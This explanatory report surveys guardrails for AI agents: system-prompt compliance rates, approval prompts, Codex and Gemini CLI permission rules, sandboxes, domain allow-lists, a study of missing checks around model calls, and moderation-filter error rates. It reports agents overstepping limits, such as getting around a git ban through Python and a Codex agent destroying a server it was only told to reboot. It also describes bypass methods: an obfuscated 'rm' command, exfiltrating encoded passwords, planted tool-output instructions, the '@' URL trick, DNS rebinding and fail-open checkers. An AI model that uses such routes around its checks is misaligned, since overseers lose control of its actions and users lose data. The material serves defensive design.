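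Models also differed widely. GPT 5.4 at its medium reasoning setting followed the system prompt in 98.3% of conflicts, while Qwen 3 235B did so in 60.4%. If operators can choose the model, the same instruction can therefore be a fairly strong guardrail in one installation and a weak one in another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found an even sharper split among eight models given conflicting instructions about format and style. Some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others the instruction's source made no difference.

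The wording of a rule also affects how often models follow it. McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain rule to 93.2% with a firmer version that told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When a third version also required a scripted refusal, the score dropped to 85.0%. But for that version they counted a reply as a failure even if the model kept the rule and refused in different words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the rule more often.

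The benchmark also tested the kind of warning that most vendors' prompts seem to lack. When a tool's output contained a planted instruction, models resisted it 63.4% of the time without a warning in the system prompt and 76.2% of the time with a detailed one. The benefit varied widely between models. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

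McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Most of the conflicts involved harmless requests, such as saying a forbidden word, so the rates don't measure how often a model would help with something dangerous. Each test also had only one user message, so the tests didn't cover customers who keep arguing.

Real requests can also involve several rules at once. A customer might ask in one message for a refund and the driver's phone number, and the support chat should help with the first and decline the second. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated such requests for 30 simulated companies. Nine models made errors on 33.1% of the requests. A correct reply had to include some things and leave out others, so an error could mean withholding help or revealing too much.

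OpenAI uses prompt instructions even to tell an agent when to ask the user before acting. For GPT-5.6, it puts this confirmation policy in the system message so that it can update the policy quickly and developers can adapt it. In OpenAI's tests, the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on confirmations for payments and high-stakes messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 on general confirmations. If these scores are the share of correct decisions, the models got 6 or 7 in 100 general cases wrong. A program that always pauses for confirmation before certain actions doesn't depend on the model to ask.

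## How do agents limit what the model can do?

An agent needs checks on its actions as well as its words, because a reply with nothing offensive in it can still do damage. The command `rm -rf build` deletes a folder but contains no insult, threat or secret, so a text filter that looks for those would not stop it. The harm depends on what the folder contained and whether anyone has a copy. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) makes a similar point about Llama Guard, whose verdict on a deletion command depends on the surrounding text and not on whether the deletion can be undone.

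An agent can also leak data without attracting attention. In one of Yang's examples, an agent reads a settings file that contains passwords, encodes it and sends it in a web request. Each step is common in programming. The developer may not notice the leak afterwards either, because commands and file reads can have effects that never appear in the finished code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

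Some of the damage agents do comes from ordinary requests. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger complained to the Codex project that the agent had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of over $10,000. This is one user's account, but a request to reboot a server would not trigger a moderation filter.

### Approval prompts

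An approval prompt is a branch in the code just before the tool runs:

```
if needs_approval(call) and not user_says_yes(call):
    return "The user rejected this action."
run(call)
```

If every route to `run` passes through this branch, no call that `needs_approval` flags can start until the user approves it. The protection then depends on whether `needs_approval` flags the risky calls and whether the user understands what the call will do.

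Codex has several policies for when to ask the user for approval. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the `untrusted` policy asks about everything except known-safe read commands, `on-request` asks when Codex needs to leave its sandbox, and `never` turns prompts off. For tools from outside services, Codex relies partly on the tools' own labels. A tool labelled as destructive always needs approval, but a destructive tool without the label might not trigger a prompt.

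Developers also have to decide what an agent does when nobody is there to approve an action. In an August 2026 version, Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* treats "ask the user" as "deny" when the program runs unattended, so it fails closed.

A single approval can also last beyond the current session. If a Gemini CLI user chooses "Allow for all future sessions", the program saves a rule that covers the current mode and all more permissive ones. Codex similarly writes a rule to a file when a user adds a command to the allow list.

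### Permission rules

A permission rule settles the matter without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Rules*, in a May 2026 version, describes rules that compare the start of a command with a pattern:

```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "add"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["rm"],         decision = "forbidden")
```

The third possible decision is `prompt`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

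Gemini CLI applies the rule with the highest priority instead. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and the program adds a base number that depends on where the rule comes from, such as 1 for built-in rules, 4 for the user's and 5 for an administrator's:

```
final priority = base + priority / 1000
```

A user's rule with priority 10 scores 4.010, so it overrides a built-in rule with priority 999, which scores 1.999. Between two rules from the same user, an "allow" at priority 200 overrides a "deny" at 100. A new rule can therefore allow something that an older rule denied. In Codex, by contrast, an added "allow" can't override a matching "forbidden".

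A rule guarantees the same decision for every call that matches it, whatever instructions or false information the model was given. But an agent can get around a rule by writing a command in a form the rule doesn't match. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by calling git's functions from a Python script. Yang gives a simpler example, `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which deletes files without containing the text `rm -rf`.

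Denying a whole tool is much stronger than denying only commands that start with `rm -rf`, which leaves the rest of the shell available. When a Gemini CLI rule denies a tool outright, the program also removes it from the list of tools given to the model. This restriction is close to capability-bound, provided no other tool can do the same job.

Rules can also have no effect. In the August 2026 version, Gemini CLI ignored policies stored in a project's own folder, and an underscore in an MCP server's name could make rules for that server fail silently.

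### Sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network access while a command runs. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, and a separate sandbox on Windows. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) reports that Codex still enforced file and network limits on all three systems in November 2026.

In the default mode for local work, commands can write only to the project's workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that a command starts inherit the same limits. Using a Python script therefore doesn't get the agent around these limits, because the script can't write anywhere the original command couldn't.

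Codex also makes a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including `.codex`, which can contain permission rules. If the agent could write there, it might be able to give itself new permissions.

The guarantee depends on the operating system and the set-up. On Linux, if bubblewrap is missing, Codex falls back to a bundled helper that needs a kernel feature some distributions restrict, and it shows a warning if the helper can't work. The guarantee also covers only actions that go through the sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run at set points), according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* as of December 2026. Those tools, servers and hooks need separate controls.

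A sandbox allows any action within its limits, including harmful ones. For example, an agent with write access to the workspace can delete a week of uncommitted work. Narrower limits reduce the possible harm. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July 2026, lets the agent edit a project but denies access to files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

Vyskočil and colleagues go further and treat the agent as untrusted. They run it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and keep secrets outside. The access key for the model provider must also stay outside, which is awkward because the agent needs it to work. Their design relies on the operating system and the container software, so it doesn't protect against an attack that breaks out of the container.

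### Domain limits

A browser agent reads pages that strangers wrote and can type data into their forms. Limiting the domains it may visit reduces both risks. The check looks like this:

```
host = hostname(url)
if host in ALLOWED and host not in DENIED: open_page(url)
else:                                      refuse(url)
```

The code must compare the host name with the trusted names, rather than search the whole address for them. The address `https://shop.example@attacker.example/` starts with a trusted name but leads to `attacker.example`, because a browser treats the text before the `@` as a login name. Browser Use's tests for login text in addresses cover this kind of mistake.

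Codex applies similar rules to its commands' network traffic once the user turns them on. `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. These details are easy to get wrong. For example, OpenAI's sample configuration allows `*.github.com`, which wouldn't include `github.com` under these rules.

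In an attack called DNS rebinding, a host name points to a public address when the program checks it and to a machine on the private network when the program connects. To reduce this risk, Codex blocks host names that point to private addresses and names it fails to look up. OpenAI warns that this doesn't eliminate the risk, since full protection would require the connection to use the exact address that Codex checked.

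A domain limit restricts requests to permitted hosts, but only if they pass through its check. Redirects, background requests and separate programs therefore need to pass through it too. Even then, a page on a permitted site can contain planted instructions, and Yang describes an agent that sends out a customer database over an allowed connection.

### One command in Codex, from reply to execution

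Suppose a developer has saved the `git add` and `rm` rules above and asks Codex to prepare changes for a commit and clean up. The steps below follow OpenAI's documentation from May and June 2026.

1. The model replies with a tool call: `["bash", "-lc", "git add . && rm -rf build"]`. It asks to run this outside the sandbox, because `git add` writes to the `.git` folder, which is read-only inside.
2. Codex recognizes `bash -lc` as a wrapper that can hide several commands. It parses the script and splits it into `git add .` and `rm -rf build`.
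3. The first command matches the "allow" rule and the second matches the "forbidden" rule. The stricter decision wins, so Codex blocks the whole script without a prompt.

Without the rule for `rm`, the second command would match no rule, and the permission for `git add` wouldn't extend to it. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex would then ask the developer for approval. If the developer approved, Codex would run both commands outside the sandbox, without its file and network limits.

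If a script contains redirections, variables or wildcards, Codex treats the whole script as one command that starts with `bash -lc` instead of splitting it.

| Command requested outside the sandbox | What Codex compares with the rules | Result with the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| `git add .` | One command | Runs without a prompt |
| `git add . && rm -rf build` | Two commands | Blocked |
| `git add . && rm -rf build > log.txt` | One script starting with `bash -lc` | Neither rule matches, so Codex asks |
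| `python clean.py` | One command | Neither rule matches, so Codex asks |

OpenAI calls its handling of complex scripts conservative, which is true for "allow" rules, since a rule that allows `git add` doesn't apply to a complex script containing it. But the "forbidden" rule for `rm` doesn't apply to such scripts either, so the agent asks the user instead of blocking them. If a user tired of these questions allowed everything starting with `bash -lc`, the agent would run all such scripts without asking.

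### How many requirements can fixed rules enforce?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, first released in April 2026) studies how much of an agent's safety policy ordinary code can enforce. The paper calls such checks symbolic guardrails because a program applies them by logic, without a model's judgement. It covers domain-specific agents, such as an airline's booking assistant, which have a fixed job and a limited set of tools.

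The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 49, the agent received no safety requirements, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining "unsafe". Only seven had requirements precise enough to verify, which developers need before they can write a check.

For the second part, they used two of those seven, τ²-Bench (airline bookings) and CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant), and added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no such policy, so they generated one with language models. They then judged whether any of six kinds of check could enforce each requirement.

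| Kind of check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to the customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message |
| User confirmation | The program asks before a cancellation, instead of leaving this to the model |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |
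| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data away from the agent |

Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in three benchmarks: 42 of 51 in τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench. Of those 93, 88 need only the first four kinds of check, which take little work to build.

The remaining requirements concern things like tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer types "compensation", but it would then also block the tool for customers who ask in other words, such as "I want my money back".

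The 74% figure depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks and is based on weighting every requirement equally, although some matter far more than others. The medical policy might also look different if a hospital had written it. Coding agents are a harder case, because their tasks are open-ended and a shell command can do almost anything. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a verifiable policy that applied across tasks.

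In the third part, the researchers ran agents with and without the checks. Both versions had the full policy in the system prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

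When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, its violation rate rose to 62%. The rate was 78% when the agent could make only general-purpose web requests instead of using specific tools.

With the checks on, violations fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocked and counted them, so a bug in a check would have gone unnoticed. Task success is a more informative measure. It rose in every comparison, though the gains in τ²-Bench weren't statistically significant, and the rise from 68% to 70% was a single task out of 50. In MedAgentBench, the gain was significant against the version with the same tools, but not against the one with general web requests, which had already reached 64%. So the checks didn't reduce task success and sometimes improved it. Hong and colleagues think they help because a blocked call returns an error that explains the problem, and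 the model then tries something else.

Even a simple check needs trustworthy inputs. In the airline test, the cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a user ID, but the model supplies that ID. An attacker could pass the check by persuading the model to enter the ticket owner's ID. A real application should take the ID from the login session.

### Rules, model judges and tired users

A model that reads the conversation might be able to tell whether the user wanted a deletion, which fixed rules can't do. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex, in which a second agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so they needed no review.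 The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer reduces interruptions from 720 to three, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of its 713 approvals were mistakes, which matters most for safety. If the reviewer crashes or returns something unreadable, the action doesn't run, but a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one. Vyskočil and colleagues also object that an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick two in the same way.

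AgentTrust combines the approaches, applying rules first and offering an optional model judge for unclear cases. With its standard rules, it gave the right verdict in 95% of 300 test scenarios. It reached 96.7% on a separate set of 630, but Yang had already patched the rules before that test, so it may do worse on new attacks. An error rate of 3% to 5% is low for a warning system, but at that rate an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day would get wrong verdicts every day.

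Asking a person avoids some of these errors, but only if the person reads the request. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers were self-reported. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all".

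In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules they wrote in advance stopped fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarize that experiment in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. That is a good reason to be careful with features that turn an approval into a permanent rule.

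Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not just one action. Otherwise, when a user refuses a `git` command, the agent may try to do the same thing from a Python script, and the user has to recognize it.

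## Do the checks cover what they need to?

Code doesn't show what its checks ought to cover, so judging them requires a separate list of requirements. In a study published in October 2026, Weng and colleagues derived such lists for 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, call a model, and compared the lists with the code. The agents have code checks both before and after the call at 82% of these places, but they meet every listed requirement at only 5.3%. The 5.3% figure depends on whether the lists are right.

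### What a model call needs

The study treats each list as a contract, an idea from conventional software engineering. A function's contract states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards, so that other code can rely on it. A model's reply comes with no such guarantee, so the program around the model has to provide one, in three phases. Pre-conditions limit when the program calls the model and with what input. Prompt constraints shape the request, for example through instructions or a required output format. Post-conditions limit which replies the program will act on.

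Post-conditions matter especially in agents, because so many model replies directly determine what the program does. Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 separate outputs and traced where each one goes. Of these, 48% can decide what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those take effect without a person seeing them first. The deciding output is often free text rather than a choice from a fixed list. For example, the coding agent Aider adds to the chat every file named in a reply. In the research system STORM, each model call's output feeds into the next in chains of up to 12 steps, so an instruction planted early could affect a much later decision.

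### Deriving the rules without seeing the code

People who read a program's code first tend to accept its omissions as normal. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four LLM agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see:

1. A specification agent reads the code around a call and describes what the call is for. Every statement has to stay true if the developers replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
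2. A derivation agent sees only this description. It works out how the call could fail and proposes constraints that would prevent the failures.
3. An extraction agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that the program already has, with the file and line for each.
4. A comparison agent gets the description and both lists, and gives each expected constraint a verdict.

The derivation agent can add a constraint only if it has a concrete example of a failure that would happen without it. The constraint must also not reject legitimate behavior or repeat what other constraints cover. The agent then decides which phase the constraint belongs in and how strong it must be: prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound.

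A call site that serves several purposes, such as planning for one part of the program and summarizing for another, gets a separate contract for each. The final dataset has 579 contracts with 2,699 expected constraints. It also has 5,017 constraints that the agents found in the code.

The shop's support chat can illustrate the verdicts. Suppose a call site lets the model request the cancellation of an order:

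| Expected constraint | What the code does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has logged in | Checks this on every route | Satisfied |
| The order belongs to the customer | Checks this on the website but not in the phone app | Partial |
| The order hasn't shipped | Mentions this only in the system prompt | Misplaced |
| The requested tool is on the model's list | Nothing | Missing |
| An unreadable reply never cancels an order | Treats an unreadable reply as a request to cancel | Conflicting |

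"Misplaced" means that the program covers the constraint too late or too weakly. Every verdict except "satisfied" counts as a gap:

```
gap rate = expected constraints with a gap / all expected constraints
         = 4 / 5 = 80%
```

This call site has one check before the call (the login) and one after it (the order's owner), so someone who only counted checks would record it as guarded.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work. Two of them independently judged each of 17,428 items, and the third settled the 604 disagreements. They checked most steps in full, including every expected constraint and every verdict, and sampled the two largest steps. Agreement was high at every step, with Gwet's AC1 between 0.91 and 0.99. But at one minute per item, the work would take each of the first two reviewers about 290 hours, and deciding whether a check covers every path through a large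 program can take much longer.

### What the programs enforce

The programs enforce 78% of the constraints found in their code. About 70% are code-checked and 8% are capability-bound. The rest are prompt-only, meaning the prompt tells the model to comply but nothing enforces it. Nearly all of these are in the prompt phase, where they make up 67% of the constraints.

Code can't enforce some of these rules, but it can always test the 268 rules, in 27 systems, that concern form, such as the length of a list or the exact names allowed in it. TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, has a rule that its market analyst must pick at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

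Many of the enforced constraints aren't guardrails in the usual sense. The two most common mechanisms that run after a model call extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) and handle errors or retry (479). The count also includes settings such as a fixed temperature, which controls how much replies vary. The mechanisms that most resemble guardrails are limits on the available tools and models (207), approval or other gates before the program uses an output (185), and allow-lists or range checks (114). Together they account for 506 (13%) of the 3,917 constraints enforced by code or by a missing capability. A developer could therefore have a lot of code around a model call that keeps the program running but does little to limit what the model can do.

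The programs do not give stronger protection to riskier calls, where the output can steer the program or run as code. Among the constraints on these calls, 6.7% are capability-bound, compared with 9.8% for other calls. Of the 23 systems with enough constraints on both kinds of call to compare, 18 give the riskier calls no stronger protection.

### What the programs leave out

The comparison agent and its reviewers found gaps in 1,697 of the 2,699 expected constraints, or 63%. The gap rate differs by phase, in a surprising order:

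| Phase | Constraints in the code | Share enforced by the program | Gap rate of expected constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1,450 | 99% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 1,617 | 33% | 47% |
| After the call | 1,950 | At least 97% | 72% |

Programs enforce almost all the post-conditions they have, but post-conditions also have the highest gap rate, the share of necessary constraints that programs don't fully cover. For example, a program may check in code that a reply parses but still run a command that nobody asked for. The prompt phase has the lowest gap rate, probably because a constraint expected there often requires only an instruction in the prompt.

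The study counts 63% of expected constraints as "unmet", but in most of these cases the program does something about the problem, though not enough. Of all expected constraints, 39% are partial, 4% are misplaced, 15% are missing and 5% conflict with the code. "Unmet" is therefore a bit harsh for all four groups, since the code ignores or contradicts only 20% of the expected constraints.

Capability limits are the hardest guardrails to get right. When a constraint should be enforced by withholding a capability, programs do this in only 25% of cases. They use a weaker code check in 40% and a prompt instruction in 8%, and they have nothing in about 27%. For example, an agent that only needs to read files might also have a tool for deleting them, with only a code check to restrict its use.

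### Ten kinds of gap

Weng and colleagues sorted the gaps by cause, and ten patterns cover all but 12 of them.

| Pattern | Gaps | Systems (of 40) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | 34 | Continue doesn't check the prompt before a call |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | 27 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | 32 | Codewhale doesn't tell a model to treat the user's request as data |
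| Faulty request assembly | 93 | 27 | PentAGI puts raw tool output into a prompt |
| Partial format check | 249 | 32 | STORM can write an empty section into an article |
| Unchecked content | 253 | 34 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 30 | JARVIS treats any answer without "yes" as "no tool needed" |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | 28 | Goose accepts names of tools that it never offered |
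| Prompt-only check | 43 | 12 | Gemini CLI trusts the model's own flag that nothing changed |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | 28 | SWE-agent limits replies to one action, but only for function calls |

Unvalidated actions are the most obvious safety problem in the table. The program has a list of the tools it offered the model, so one line of code could check the requested name against it. Without that check, a model that makes up a tool name, or copies one from a malicious page, may call a tool that the developers meant to withhold. About 73% of these gaps occur where the output can control what the program does or run as code.

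Path-dependent checks are the code-level version of a skipped guardrail, and a developer who tests only the main route won't notice the gap.

In this study, "fail-open handling" has a broader meaning than usual and includes any case where the program replaces an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. JARVIS defaults to calling no tool, which may leave the user without an answer but doesn't let a dangerous action through. STORM and Gemini CLI are more worrying because they default to approval.

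### STORM's topic check

STORM writes encyclopedia-style articles, and it rejects a user's topic only if the model's verdict begins with "No". Some possible replies show where this rule goes wrong:

| Model's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| `Yes.` | Approved |
| `No. The input violates reason 2` | Rejected |
| `no, this topic is unsuitable` | Approved |
| `**No.**` | Approved |
| `I can't help with that.` | Approved |
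| `Nothing wrong with this topic.` | Rejected |

The refusal is the worst case because a model is most likely to refuse when the topic is most clearly harmful. In the last row, the check makes the opposite mistake and fails a harmless topic because "Nothing" begins with "No".

Testing for "Yes" instead would make the check fail closed on all the unexpected replies. It would sometimes reject a good topic because the model wrote "yes" in lower case, but the user could try again. No string comparison can correct the model's judgment, so the program would still approve a harmful topic if the model judged it to be fine. The model that later writes the article might refuse, but that protection would come from its training, not from STORM's code.

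A survey that counted moderation checks would record STORM as having one, and in a narrow sense it would be right.

### Gemini CLI's policy check

Gemini CLI has an extra check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* (August 2026 copy) describes a feature that uses an LLM to write and enforce such policies based on the user's prompt. This feature is off by default.

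The model can answer that the program should allow the call, deny it or ask the user. A simplified version of the function is:

```
policy = policies.get(tool, "")      # no policy: use an empty one
try:
    reply = ask_model(policy, call)
except Error:
    return ALLOW                     # the request failed
if is_empty(reply):   return ALLOW
if not parses(reply): return ALLOW
return decision_in(reply)            # allow, deny or ask the user
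```

The real function has six return paths, and five of them allow the call. It can deny the call only if it gets a reply it can parse. Two guards later in the program are written to block the call if a checker crashes, but this function's failures never trigger them because it returns an ordinary "allow" for each one.

Most calls probably get a reply that parses, and those take the sixth path, where the check uses the model's answer. The other five paths matter when the service is down or overloaded, or when an attacker can cause a failure. For instance, a planted instruction might lead the agent to propose a tool call so long that the checking request fails.

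The setting `security.enableConseca` turns the feature on. The feature appears to come from Conseca, a system that two Google researchers proposed in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025). In Conseca, a model writes a policy for each task, using only information that the developer trusts. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work e-mails, the policy might allow it to send messages only from the user's address, only to colleagues and only with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy and blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow.

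In that design, the model can write a bad policy, but it can't misjudge an individual action or let one through by failing to answer. The version that Weng and colleagues describe uses a model to check every call, so it loses the original design's predictable enforcement. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's early test, the stricter approach modestly reduced the number of tasks completed. Their agent completed an average of 12 out of 20 synthetic tasks with Conseca, 14 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change.

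Gemini CLI falls short of a standard similar to one that researchers at Google had already published, so there is less reason to suspect that an LLM invented it. The practical harm is harder to judge. Google describes the feature as an additional layer, so a user in the default approval mode should still see the normal prompts when the checker fails. A failure would matter more to someone who approves everything automatically and relies on the checker to catch mistakes. The study later screens for exploitable gaps, and would exclude this one because the feature is off by default.

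### How strict is the 5.3% figure?

A call site counts toward the 5.3% only if it satisfies its whole contract, so a program can score low on this measure without missing many checks. The average call site has 5.5 expected constraints. If a program met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 56% of its call sites would satisfy all of them. The agents in the study do much worse than that. The median call site satisfies one third of its contract, which gives a better idea of the typical case.

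A constraint also counts as "satisfied" only if the program enforces it on every path, so one missed path makes it a gap. This strict standard is reasonable for security, since an attacker needs only one path, but less so for a constraint that keeps a summary from being empty.

Four systems that accompany research papers (JARVIS, STORM, Agent S and Agent Laboratory) also account for 157 of the 496 call sites (32%). Codex and Cline have far more stars but only two call sites each, because an agent can send most of its work through one central loop. The pooled 5.3% therefore reflects research prototypes more than the agents that most people use.

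The gap rate is less sensitive to this. The median system has gaps in 64% of its expected constraints, almost the same as the pooled rate of 63%. 33 of the 40 systems have gaps in more than half of their expected constraints, and the best system has gaps in 33%. The rate is also unrelated to program size, so the claim that coverage is usually incomplete is better supported than the exact share of call sites with complete coverage.

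### Who decides what a call site needs?

The expected contract is a judgment about what the code ought to do. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints. Their main reply is that the reviewers judged every expected constraint without access to the code. The reviewers asked whether each constraint was necessary, whether it was too strict, and whether it had the right phase and strength. An audit of the review sessions found that no reviewer had opened the code.

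This is a serious safeguard, but it has limits. The same two people also checked the descriptions against the code in other sessions, so they may have remembered some of what they saw. They were judging constraints that an LLM had already written. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted their answers toward them. The study didn't test experts, who may resist this better. A stronger check would be to have a few outside engineers write contracts from scratch for a sample of call sites, and then see how many of the 63% remain.

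The reviewers increased the number of expected constraints from the agents' 2,438 to 2,699, and the number of contracts from 537 to 579. At about 4.5 constraints each, the 42 extra contracts would explain roughly 190 of the 261 additional constraints, so most of the additions seem to come from contracts the agents had missed rather than from gaps in the contracts they had found.

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next, which *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) lists as a threat to research that uses LLMs. If the specification agent misunderstands the purpose of a call, the derivation agent will write sensible constraints for the wrong purpose. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by having people check each step before using its output.

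A subtler objection is that the specification agent sees the code, so its description could copy the program's own choices into the expected contract. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this. Leaving them out changes the gap rate by less than one percentage point, and the affected contracts have no fewer gaps than the others. Weng and colleagues add that 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, so they couldn't have been copied from it. Both replies are good, but they address the less worrying error, since copying would make the gap rate look too low. Critics of the 63% will suspect that it is too high because the contracts require too much. The study's only defences against that charge are its rules for admitting constraints, the reviewers' opinion and its runtime tests.

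### Reliability or safety?

The derivation agent looks for five kinds of failure: calls the program shouldn't make, departures from the task, malformed replies, errors of meaning and harmful effects. Only the last is directly about harm. For example, a user would want STORM's empty section and AgenticSeek's empty summary fixed, but neither defect makes the program dangerous.

Weng and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the contracts that almost none of the call sites are safe. Their own later analysis found that the missing constraint lies on a path to a security failure for only 114 of the 1,697 gaps, or 7%. The contracts do support the different but still important claim that the presence of checks is weak evidence that they are complete. This also applies to the 157 agent repositories, where over 90% of the projects with a risky capability had an approval or authorization control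 somewhere in the code.

The study provides even less information about harmful text, because it left out plain chatbots and question-answering systems. Contracts for these systems might be shorter, because a reply that only appears on a screen can't start a program. But they would need content constraints that are hard to write precisely, such as a rule for when a question about medicines becomes a request for dangerous advice.

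*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that includes such applications and defines defects differently. It examined 100 open-source applications that retrieve documents and add them to the model's prompt, including 41 that answer questions and 18 chatbots. The researchers started from 320 defect reports that they could confirm, because the developers had fixed the bug or because the researchers could reproduce it. They grouped the defects into 18 patterns and then searched all 100 applications for each pattern.

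Shao and colleagues found more than three types of defect in 77 of the applications, and 83 didn't validate the format of the input to the model. So weak code around model calls is common even when real bug reports, rather than an LLM's list of requirements, define what counts as a defect. But they link only two of their 18 patterns to security, and none of the 18 is a missing or inadequate moderation filter.

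## How often do moderation filters miss harmful text or block harmless text?

A moderation filter can be wrong even if a program calls it on every route and acts on its results. In tests from 2026, guard models missed from under 2% to 84% of harmful text and wrongly flagged from almost none to more than half of harmless text, depending on the model, its settings and the test.

Two rates describe these errors:

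```
true positive rate  = harmful texts flagged  / all harmful texts
false positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts
```

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that a filter flags. A filter with 90% recall has a miss rate of 10%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the shop's support chat receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

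| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |

The filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only about 4% (90 of 2,088). It is low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the 2% of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same filter would have a precision of 98%.

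If the shop sends flagged messages to an employee, that person reads about 23 of them to find each harmful one, which may be manageable. If the shop automatically blocks every flagged message, it blocks almost 2,000 harmless ones.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured these rates for Tuteliq, a commercial text-safety service, using 2,332 synthetic messages on topics such as fraud and bullying. In English, Tuteliq caught 88.6% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 88% of flags would be correct if one message in ten were harmful, 41% if one in a hundred were, and 6% at the shop's rate of one in a thousand. Ordinary messages might cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones. A software company commissioned the study.

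### Guard models on the same texts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models on about 1,200 texts, half of them harmful, from six public benchmarks. The last two columns apply the measured rates to the shop's 100,000 messages.

| Guard model | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 11 | 13,100 |
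| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 17 | 18,700 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 35 | 4,800 |
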